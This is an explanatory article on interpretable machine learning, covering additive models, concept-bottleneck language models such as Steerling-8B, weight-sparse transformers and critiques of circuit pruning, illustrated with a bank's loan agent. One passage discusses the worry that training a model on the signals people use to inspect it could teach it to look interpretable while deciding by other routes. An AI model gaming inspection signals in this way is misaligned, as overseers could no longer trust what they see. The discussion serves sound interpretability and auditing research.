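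The results differ partly because the studies use different datasets and compare against different models. Together they show that accurate prediction does not always require an opaque model. A bank considering a switch to a readable model should still expect to lose some accuracy on many datasets, and it can measure that loss on its own past loans before deciding.

The bank would also have to try several readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods, but no opaque ones, on 216 datasets. EBMs performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, EBMs had only a slight advantage, most of the other methods had overlapping results, and no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would perform best. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer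 to train.

### When a readable model misleads

An exact account of an additive model's calculation can still give a false impression of what matters. Suppose the bank's data include total debt and credit-card balance, which almost always rise and fall together. One version of the model might subtract 1.2 for total debt and nothing for the card balance, while another subtracts 0.6 for each. The bank would refuse the same people under either version, but its letters would give different reasons. Each letter would accurately report the calculation behind it without establishing which debt makes default more likely.

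*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) uses artificial data to show that a model can be almost as accurate with the wrong input. The outcome depended directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 was almost equal to the square of input 3. A neural additive model using inputs 1, 5 and 6 had an average error of 0.528. Replacing input 5 with input 3 raised the error only to 0.539, although anyone reading the second model would think that input 3 affected the outcome directly. Some developers penalise correlation between a model's curves during training, but in another example the curves became less correlated and still depended on each other nonlinearly.

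The Rashomon effect makes an accurate, readable model more likely to exist, but it also means that other models, equally accurate and readable, may explain the same data differently. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

Readable models also stop being readable when they have more parts than people can follow at once, a limit Rudin puts at about seven. A table with 30 columns has 435 possible pairs of columns, and a model that used a tenth of them would have over 40 contour maps to check, one for each pair. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps learned by standard methods are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. Koike instead restricts each map to a single smooth hill, which can be lopsided. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted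 pairs.

### Text, images and actions have no ready-made columns

All these models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as income. The brightness of a single pixel has no such meaning, because moving the camera slightly puts another part of the scene at that pixel. A rule list with three pixel conditions would be useless despite being short, and Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels.

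Words have more meaning than pixels, but a word's contribution still depends on the words around it. "Missed a payment" and "never missed a payment" both contain "missed", and an additive model would have to give that word the same contribution in both. Pair terms could handle "never missed", but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words. An agent's actions are also difficult to model this way, because a GAM produces one number, whereas the loan agent has to choose a database query, interpret the result and write a letter.

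One solution is to have a neural network create the meaningful inputs. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, then adds up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can read the final sum, but a neural network still computes the similarities. Concept layers apply a related idea to language models. A bank can also have a language model fill in the columns, then use written rules to make the decision.

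### Changing the network's arithmetic

Other researchers have tried to make the network's operations easier to read. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. This sum equals the length of the weight list times the length of the input list times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos network, as Gao and colleagues describe it, fixes the length of the weight list at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9, which is a close match, becomes 0.81, while a poor match of 0.3 becomes only 0.09.

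In this design, a unit can respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For any one input, the network's computation can be written as a weighted sum of the input values, which shows how much each pixel or token contributed. Researchers have converted existing language models to this design through further training. But the weights in the sum change with every input, so a clerk could see how the model handled one application without learning how it would treat the next. Gao and colleagues also list less expressive power and less efficient training among the drawbacks of this family of designs.

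Kolmogorov–Arnold networks apply a learned curve at each connection, where an ordinary network multiplies by a learned weight. They build on a theorem that any continuous function of several inputs can be written using only addition and functions of one variable. Multiplication shows how this works:

x × y = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The equation xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 gives the product of x and y without multiplying them together. Its right-hand side adds and subtracts x and y, then applies a curve, in this case a square, to each result. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns curves like this from data, and a person can plot each one. In some cases researchers can prune a trained network and replace the remaining curves with a short formula.

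The number of curves grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the theorem's form, a function of n inputs needs n × (2n + 1) inner curves, which is 21 for three inputs but more than 100 million for the 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V4's running state. Practical networks can use other arrangements, but Gao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hou and colleagues that found heavy computing requirements, unstable training and worse results than standard networks as models or inputs grew. Plotting every curve would not make a large network readable either, because most curves take sums of earlier curves as their input, and those sums don't correspond to any named quantity.

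## Language models built around named concepts

Designers can give names to a network's internal quantities by choosing a list of concepts first and training the network to match them. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with the concept bottleneck, which splits a model into two parts. The first part scores the input on every concept in the list. The second part computes the output from those scores alone.

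### From input to concepts to output

Suppose the bank chooses three concepts: missed payments, unstable income and high debt. A neural network reads an application and scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The second part adds the scores up with fixed weights:

2.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.7 = 2.8

The bank declines any application with a total above 2, so it declines this one. If a clerk discovers that the missed payment was a recording error, she can set the first score to 0. The total then falls to 1.0 and the application passes. The sum is as easy to read as a scoring card, but the input can be a scanned letter.

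As Madsen and colleagues explain, training such a model requires two losses, or measures of error that training tries to reduce. The concept loss compares the network's concept scores with labels for the same cases. The prediction loss compares the final output with the right answer. Without the concept loss, the network could use the slot called "missed payments" for anything that improved its predictions. Even with it, the prediction loss can move a score away from its label if both parts of the model are trained together. Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the parts separately and giving the second part the correct labels instead of the network's scores.

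### What a strict bottleneck loses and a hybrid leaks

Suppose the applicant encloses a letter explaining that she paid late because the bank's website was down. The network can process the letter, but none of the three concepts covers her explanation, so the second part never receives it. Gao and colleagues report that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy in this way. The problem is worse for a language model, because choosing the next word depends on spelling, grammar and countless facts that no list of concepts would include.

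Hybrid models therefore add an unlabelled channel, which carries whatever information the concepts leave out. This recovers accuracy but weakens the guarantee. If the unlabelled channel also carries information about the missed payment, the model may still decline after the clerk sets the named score to 0.

Information can also leak into the named concepts. Because a score is a number rather than a yes or no, the second part of the model could use the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 to infer something about the applicant's neighbourhood. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of that concept would be correct, but its label would describe only part of what it encoded.

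Later designs handle these problems differently. CB-LLM, which Gao and colleagues describe as a hybrid for language models, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the unlabelled channel. Typically, one network is trained to recover the concepts from the channel while the main model is trained to prevent this. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which captures more nuance but leaves more room for hidden information.

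Other designs need no labels in advance. In Codebook Features, the model learns a list of entries, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. Backpack models give every word several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors, that are meant to capture its different meanings. The model multiplies each sense vector by a weight that cannot be negative, adds up the results and converts the sum into scores for the next token. A reader can look up which sense of which word raised a score. However, the network chooses the weights based on the whole text, and the sense vectors do not show how it does so.

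### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the hybrid design to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They first needed a list of concepts covering most of what people write about, and labels for a training set far too large for people to read.

The team started with 6.6 million documents, cut them into 44 million passages and had an existing language model tag each passage with 10 to 15 short phrases. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Software sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. The team discarded about 17,000 groups that looked incoherent, had the language model write a name and description for each of the others, and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone and similar attributes,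 the list had 33,732 entries. A smaller model then used the list to tag 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The smaller model's labels fit new passages loosely. A language model acting as judge gave them an average rating of 2.94, on a scale where 2 means barely present and 3 means moderately present.

The researchers also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most characteristic of a concept and tried to name it. They reported a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and an incoherent one in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72. The machine-written names were therefore about as good as those people would produce, at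 least for this sample. However, the names describe patterns in the text, and neither test measured whether the trained model uses each concept in the way its name suggests.

The list consists mostly of topics, 38 per cent of them in science. This focus on topics limits what the list can reveal about a decision. A refused borrower could learn from a label such as "consumer credit" what the letter is about, but not why the bank refused her. A bank examiner might learn more from the 38 labels for references to demographic groups, since she could check whether any of them contributed to a refusal.

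### Splitting a score into three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens, fills in the one it predicts with the highest confidence, and repeats until the block is complete, whereas the loan agent's model writes from left to right. Steerling-8B is otherwise a fairly ordinary stack of layers, followed by the concept layer and then the final multiplication that produces the token scores.

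At each position, the layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 named concepts, and for about 101,000 more that the model learns without labels. Each concept also has a direction, a fixed list of numbers with the same length as the state. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results gives a named part, k, and an unnamed part, u. Whatever remains of the original state h is the rest, ε = h − k − u. The score of a token y is then

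score of y = k·W + u·W + ε·W

where W is the list of weights for token y in the final multiplication, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose the model is about to write its verdict on the loan, and the two candidate words have these scores:

| Source of the score | "decline" | "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
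| Unnamed learned concepts | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Named concepts supply 2.5 of the 4.0 points for "decline", or 62.5 per cent. Unnamed concepts and the rest of the score supply the other 37.5 per cent. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and named concepts account for 0.1 of the 1.0-point lead that "decline" has over the other word. This could easily happen with topics, because a concept like "consumer credit" makes both words more likely. A borrower told that 62.5 per cent of the score came from named concepts could still have no explanation for 90 per cent of that lead.

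Madsen and colleagues' main measure, concept contribution, adds the named and unnamed concepts together, so the score for "decline" would count as 90 per cent explained. (The formula uses absolute sizes because contributions can be negative.) Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a figure of over 84 per cent, and it reached 89 per cent after further training. The named share could be large or small in either case.

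The three parts always add up exactly because the rest is defined as whatever the concepts don't explain. This would be true even if the concepts were useless, though nearly everything would then be in the rest.

The team considered removing the rest. In trials with a smaller model, removing it automatically raised concept contribution to 100 per cent but reduced the model's abilities enough that the team kept it. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished Steerling-8B, there was only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because training sometimes switched the rest off at random, so the finished model had already been trained to work without it.

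### Teaching the layer its concepts

A passage's label shows that a concept appears somewhere in it, but not at which word. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its activations at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, that probability is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64

Training pushes this figure towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise. A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, so that little is left outside both groups. A third penalises correlation between the two groups, to keep information about named concepts out of the unnamed ones.

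To limit leakage into the named concepts, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the correct labels, as Koh and colleagues had done. They did this every time at first, then half the time, and gradually stopped during the last phase of training because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use. As the replacement stops, the pressure to put extra information into the named concepts can return.

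Leakage between the two parts proved hard to control. The overlap measure rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which the team had not seen in small trials. A revised penalty lowered it from 1.91 to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. The measure also detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right test because the model adds the three parts together. A linear test is enough for that addition, but an examiner who wants to know whether information about a protected characteristic also passes through the unnamed part needs to rule out nonlinear relationships too.

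After the last phase, the layer uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. That is far fewer than 135,000, but many times the seven or so parts that Rudin thinks people can follow at once.

### Editing a concept

If a concept called "late payments" adds 0.9 to the score for "decline" and nothing to the score for "approve", setting its activation to 0 lowers the "decline" score from 4.0 to 3.1. The probability of "decline" falls from 73 to about 52 per cent, and anyone with the table of contributions can predict this before running the model. The edit doesn't remove any information about late payments that the unnamed concepts carry.

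Changing what the model writes over many tokens takes more than this. In an example from *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the prompt is about things to know before you start, and Steerling-8B continues it with advice on installing software. Adding another concept's direction to the model's state moves the text to that subject. Because the direction is added several layers before the concept layer, later layers process it, and the exact sum no longer predicts its full effect.

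Suppressing a concept by subtracting its contribution lowers the scores of words the concept had raised, but it also raises the scores of words the concept had lowered. When the team suppressed a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The team now subtracts the contribution only for words whose scores the concept raises.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

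| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the less common concepts stayed inactive, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them. The model's training had not included such interventions. The researchers then trained it to activate a concept whenever they injected its direction, and to favour words typical of that concept. Steering improved, but its combined score was still no better than the earlier model's score with a plain request in the prompt. Nguyen ran a larger test, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84 per cent of the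 text quality, but the published results compare it only with unsteered text.

### Whether the concept layer makes a model weaker

Comparing a model that has a concept layer with an otherwise identical one is the best way to measure what the layer costs. Madsen and colleagues did this with small models in four families: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For every family they set four computing budgets, trained several model sizes on each budget and estimated the lowest loss it could buy. They then fitted a curve of the form

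lowest loss = a × (compute)^b

For left-to-right models, b was −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. Ten times more compute therefore cut the loss by about 13 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it. For diffusion models, the cuts were 11 and 15 per cent.

The researchers conclude from these figures that a concept layer causes a small, fixed shift in how models scale, rather than a growing disadvantage. They do not claim that models with the layer would eventually overtake the others, although the figures, taken literally, mean that. The concept list was the same size for every model, so the layer made up 89 per cent of the smallest one and only about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The smallest models probably did badly because the layer took up so much of them, which made the improvement at larger sizes look steeper.

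The evidence covers a narrower range than this conclusion suggests. The paper describes a compute range of three orders of magnitude, but the budgets for the small models span a factor of 31 with the layer and 17 without it. Only Steerling-8B extends the range, with about 250 times the compute of the largest small-model budget, and the team compared it with a prediction instead of an otherwise identical model without the layer. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the predicted 2.61. The difference corresponds to giving the correct token a probability about 10 per cent lower than expected. But a curve can predict the loss of concept models well without showing how much better an ordinary model would have been. The study gives good reason to doubt that the penalty grows quickly, but little basis for estimating its size at 8 billion weights.

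Steerling-8B's benchmark scores cannot settle that either. The table averages the base models' scores over seven benchmarks, and the scores of the versions trained to follow instructions over a different set of six.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
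| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The developers of the other models used 2 to 16 times more compute. The base version of Steerling-8B is about 11 per cent below their average, close to the 10 per cent that Madsen and colleagues report, but the instruction version is 26 per cent below. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is well ahead in both comparisons. The concept layer may explain little of this gap. The training data contained little mathematics or code, and a schedule that hid too many tokens late in the main run damaged the model's general knowledge, which further training repaired.

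All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many weights as Steerling-8B. The instruction version of Steerling-8B solved 49 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and 10 per cent of a harder set, both of which are easy for leading systems today. Its instruction data did not cover tool use, and it did not go through the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model's reasoning. It could not do the loan agent's job, so its results do not show whether a concept layer would still work in a system that reasons at length and queries databases.

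### Whether larger models are easier to read

Madsen and colleagues claim that models with a concept layer become easier to understand as they grow. In the small models, four measures improved with compute: how much the concepts contribute, how much the named and unnamed parts overlap, how well the model detects concepts, and how well the words each concept makes more likely match its name.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret as a measure of detection, because any passage contains only a handful of the 33,732 concepts. If passages have eight labels on average, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs report a more informative figure in the release post, where the model distinguishes text with a concept from text without it 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

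To check whether concepts match their names, the researchers listed the words each concept makes most likely and had a language model rate the match from 1 to 5, where 3 means a mixture of relevant and irrelevant words and 4 means mostly on topic. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 before instruction training. The same language model had written the names, so its ratings are not independent, although the human study gives some reason to trust them.

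The trend is also weaker than claimed. Overlap in Steerling-8B was lower than predicted from the small models, but concept contribution and the match with names were both slightly worse than predicted. Model size and training data improved different measures, so no single balance of the two was best for all of them. None of the four measures shows whether a person can use the concepts to predict what the model will do.

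### What the split leaves unread

The exact sum begins at the concept layer, after nearly all of the network's computation. The earlier layers contain about 96 per cent of the weights and are no easier to interpret than those of any other language model. If "late payments" has an activation of 0.8, the sum shows how much that contributed to the verdict but not why the activation was 0.8. It may have come from the customer record or from an association between late payments and a postcode. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and promise correct answers to particular questions about an output, rather than a model that people can understand throughout.

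Steerling-8B's other explanations trace an output only partway back to its causes. The model can retrieve similar training passages, but similarity does not show that they influenced the output. It can also score each input word by moving in small steps from the marker for a hidden token to the actual word and adding up how the output responds. The model has trained on the two ends of this path but not on the blends between them, although the researchers say it has trained on every state along the path. Even a perfect score would not show how the network used the word, just as rerunning a decision with another postcode would not show how the network used the postcode.

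They also argue that their design reduces the problem of several incompatible explanations, because every training run uses the same list of concepts and the same sum. This makes explanations easier to compare. But two runs could still divide credit for the same decision differently among the concepts, or between the named and unnamed parts, and the reasons given to the borrower would then depend on which run the bank used.

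### Whether the named concepts do the work

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* responds to the release announcement with a sharper objection. Its author suspects that training a model's concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the right signals without changing what it does.

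The objection is wrong if taken literally. The scores come from the sum, so removing a concept with a nonzero contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. An ordinary probe gives no such guarantee. The steering results also show that many concepts can change whole passages of text.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the sum doesn't guarantee that a concept means only what its name says, or that the named concepts make the difference in cases that matter. Steering shows that a concept can push text towards a topic, as the team trained it to do, but not that the model relies on the concept without steering. A model could activate "late payments" whenever a file mentions them, use that activation to choose suitable vocabulary for the letter, and reach its decision through the unnamed part.

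An experiment on loan files could separate these possibilities. The bank would record the model's verdicts on applications that list a missed payment, then run each application again with that entry deleted. It would then restore the entry, set the "late payments" concept to 0 and run the applications a third time. If the two changes altered the same verdicts, the concept's name would be accurate for this task. If deleting the entry changed many verdicts and switching off the concept changed few, the information must be reaching the verdicts by another route. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, chose its measures and ran the tests described here. However, the company has published the base model's weights, so outside researchers can run experiments of this kind.

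## Networks trained to have few connections

A concept layer makes the last step of a language model readable but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Another approach is to reduce the number of connections throughout the network. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Someone who found a neuron that responds to missed payments would have to follow thousands of outgoing connections, each leading to a neuron with thousands more.

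Dense wiring also lets a network spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. This would be much harder if each neuron had only a few inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is equivalent to no connection because it multiplies whatever passes through it by zero.

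### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by larger models. Training starts with no weights forced to zero. After each adjustment, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

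The team also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They added a dense table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, so that the few connections did not have to store common pairs. The table is large but easy to read, because each entry concerns just two tokens.

A network like this still has far too many connections to study at once, so the researchers looked for the part that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For example, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

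They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they attach a switch to every node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. A second round of training then leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

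task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the penalty for each node. The target is usually a task loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so this corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86 per cent. This procedure is called pruning.

### How a circuit closes a quotation mark

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. To close the string in `print("hello`, the model must find the opening mark, identify its type and copy that information to the current position.

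The first feed-forward layer detects the opening quotation mark with two neurons. One is positive for either kind of opening mark, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The layer writes both results into the running state at the position of the opening mark.

Much later, an attention head brings the result forward. Attention multiplies a number from the current position, the query, by a number from each earlier position, the key, and uses softmax to turn the products into shares of attention. In this circuit the query is practically constant and the key comes from the first neuron. If the product is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions, the opening mark receives

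e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 0.98

of the attention. What the head copies, called the value, comes from the second neuron. If that is +1 for a double mark and 0 at the other positions, +0.98 arrives at the current position, which raises the score for a closing double mark and lowers the score for a single one. For a string that opened with a single mark, −0.98 would arrive and have the opposite effect.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even someone who didn't know the task might be able to trace the circuit by hand.

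### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one open bracket gives over 10.

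It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These are good tests because they involve the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, and because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit's description and had not used them to find the circuit.

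The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out other components that help. The team only partly explains a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Each of the three took a researcher about a day, and the team chose them because they looked simple.

### Smaller circuits, much higher costs

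Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits also passed the standard tests of sufficiency and necessity, though their sufficiency is partly expected, because pruning searches for a set of nodes that is enough for the task.

Removing more weights from a network of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. The researchers improved both by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. This spreads the connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer on average. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

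The researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion weights for each token, about a thousand times as many as a model with 50 million. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes keeping larger models readable as an unsolved problem.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than equally capable dense models, in training and in use. Setting weights to zero saves little time on current chips, which are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the software must either use the slower units or fill the fast ones mostly with zeros. Training requires further computation because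 it also calculates adjustments for the zeroed weights, to find out which should become nonzero again.

Better software and special chips would help, but the researchers don't expect either to close the gap. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs space for the wiring, which leaves less space for arithmetic. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

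Their more modest aim, proposed by Leo Gao (2025) in a forum post announcing the work, is to build a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and use it to develop a general theory of how such systems work. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could reach the circuits behind a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The paper gives no firm answer and acknowledges that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

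### Bridges to an ordinary model

A bank might use a sparse model to study its loan agent if the two models worked in corresponding ways, but it would not replace the agent with a sparse model that cost hundreds of times more to run. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to create this correspondence by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

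A bridge precedes every attention and feed-forward step. One half converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. During training, the software starts a computation in one model, converts the activations partway through and finishes the computation in the other. It penalises the sparse model if the result differs from the dense model's own prediction, which pushes the two models towards performing similar computations at the same stage.

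The researchers then found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string with a double mark, calculated the change that would make this channel indicate a single one, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect.

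Both experiments used four-layer models and a channel that the researchers picked by hand. They show that the bridge can carry some changes to the dense model, but the dense model may normally reach its answer in a different way. The team suggests training bridges only on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

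In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication using models trained on simple stories. It mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But the researcher also found that pruning could produce a readable circuit that misdescribed the model.

The clearest evidence comes from a nonsense task in the replication. In an ordinary task, the correct word after a phrase such as "when Rita ran" would be "she". In the nonsense task, it was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10. With enough components to choose from, pruning can keep a combination that produces almost any simple behaviour,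 whether or not the original model had learned it.

Circuits for real tasks also had problems, because a person could understand how a pruned circuit worked and still be wrong about the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the pronoun back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and the circuit still succeeded because the channels it kept responded almost only to names. Another node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit.

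The last experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". The two people in the training examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The researcher ran pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone.

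An auditor at the bank could make the same mistake. If she pruned a model to find a circuit that refuses applicants from certain postcodes, she might find one even if the model didn't discriminate by postcode.

Unlike OpenAI's work, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. Those circuits would also have been larger, with around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

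A commenter who works on a related method had seen similar results and suggested a stricter test. Pruning normally deletes everything outside the circuit at once, so it can produce a circuit that works only because the effects of those deletions happen to cancel out. If the test instead deletes different subsets, chosen at random or to disrupt the circuit most, a circuit that depends on this cancellation should fail.

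OpenAI's paper had already conceded part of the point, saying that its circuits would not fully pass a stricter test in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant value with one from unrelated text. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still says that the work validates its circuits with considerable rigour. That is fair for the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the full model, but most of the 20 tasks have had no such check.

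### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and noted where its predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate rules from those places for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

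To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010, and restoring it under the rule leaves an increase of 0.0001, the rule has recovered 90 per cent of the effect. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost none of the effect. A rule passes if the first test recovers at least 75 per cent and the second at most 25 per cent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applied would explain nothing.

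The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed a test on text not used to write the rule. The stricter test uses ten separate samples and requires a reliably good average.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
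| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the easier test. All the rates are lower on the stricter test, but the sparse models' advantage is proportionally larger. These results are also good evidence for sparse training, and they do not depend on the disputed pruning method.

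Even so, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test. Some of these weights may have had a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules mostly depend on one token and its neighbours and cannot easily refer to something like "this phrase is about a person". Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models tested stayed the same.

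A successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one neuron that responds to numbers and found separate rules for its nine incoming weights, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

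### Making existing models sparse

OpenAI's own summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), names two ways around the cost: extract sparse circuits from dense models, or find cheaper ways to train readable ones. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took the first route. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

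W ≈ A × B

This creates a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. The nonzero entries of A determine which few inputs feed each unit, and those of B determine which few outputs it affects. An algorithm chooses the entries so that the product behaves like W on ordinary text. Researchers can then switch the new units off one by one, as they would with neurons in a sparse model.

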